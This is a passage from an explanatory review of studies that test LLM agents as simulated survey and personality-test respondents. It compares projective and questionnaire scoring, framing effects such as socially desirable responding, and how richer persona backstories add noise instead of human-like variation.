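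Wang and colleagues compared the method with standard questionnaires, using 15 anime characters to test personality and 15 patient profiles to test risk. They used each of three small models in turn as the scorer.

| Measure | Questionnaire | Qwen3 | Phi-4-mini | Intern-S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five levels correct | 37% | 33% | 24% | 29% |
| Errors in four-letter personality type | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
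| Depression levels correct | 13% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Suicide risk levels correct | 20% | 40% | 27% | 7% |

The questionnaires did better on personality. Phi-4-mini did worse than chance, since guessing each letter of the personality type at random would give two errors on average. The projective method did better on depression, but the samples were tiny. The questionnaire got two of the 15 depression levels right and the best projective versions got six, while guessing at random among the four levels would get about four right.

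The main evidence for reduced bias comes from telling the agents they were in a job interview or a confidential counselling session. In the counselling condition, 88% of the changes in the suicide questionnaire's results were towards lower risk. With Qwen3 as the scorer, 60% of the changes in the projective results were towards higher risk, which is closer to an even split.

But an unreliable test would also produce changes in both directions. The suicide questionnaire's results in the counselling condition agreed with its original results at 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The projective test's results with Qwen3 agreed at only 0.05. Wang and colleagues attribute such low values to the small number of profiles. Even so, the experiment can't distinguish a test that resists socially desirable responding from one that gives nearly random results.

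Some results were also one-sided. With Intern-S1 as the scorer, 82% of the changes in depression risk under the job-interview framing were towards better health. Wang and colleagues don't count this as the pattern they were looking for, because overall agreement with the original results was so low.

Projective tasks avoid double endorsement because the agent never rates a trait word. If the scoring works, they could suit a researcher who only wants to know whether a character is easily influenced. They would not help someone test a new questionnaire on simulated people, because the agents would have to answer the questionnaire itself.

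### More information about the character

Adding details to a persona does not reliably improve its answers. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) compared two open models' answers with those of American participants in the World Values Survey. Personas that combined several demographic attributes did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse. The match changed little on most questions and worsened mainly on a few questions and for underrepresented groups. Petrov and colleagues had also found that GPT-4 gave more human-like answers with short generic descriptions than with demographic profiles.

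Backstories can also make answers look more human by adding noise. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that ordinary demographic personas' answers on unrelated political issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. The most recent model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, was the most extreme. Backstories and instructions to be diverse weakened these correlations, but mostly by making each persona answer more randomly. On the open model Qwen 3.8, the personas' answers were only 33% to 59% as stable as those of people who retook a survey after ten days. When Bang and colleagues forced the personas to answer consistently, the improvement disappeared.

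Noise could mislead a study of antonym pairs in the same way. Under the reconstructed formula, completely random ratings average a consistency score of 0.63, about twice the agents' 0.309 on "impressionable" and "unimpressionable". A richer persona could therefore raise the score on that pair just by making the agents less predictable. In Mercer and colleagues' study, the agents' overall averages were already above 0.63, so noise does not explain why longer biographies went with higher scores. But a researcher testing richer biographies on the worst pairs should ask each question more than once, to check that the answers have become more consistent and not just more random.

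Bang and colleagues' solution was to give each persona stable differences beyond demographics, such as how closely it follows politics, what it values and where it departs from its party. They also adjusted the answers to match overall and party-level totals from other respondents to the same survey, which is an easier test than using totals from a separate survey. On one survey, these changes brought Qwen's stability to 95% of the human level. Its correlations were about as accurate as those of the much noisier alternatives, but less accurate than those from a second sample of people.

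A line in Lee Scott's biography about how easily other people influence him would give the model a reason to accept one word and reject its opposite, which a longer list of hobbies would not. But the researcher would then have decided the answer in advance, so the questionnaire could only test whether the agent follows its biography, not how impressionable a real 18-year-old personal trainer is likely to be.
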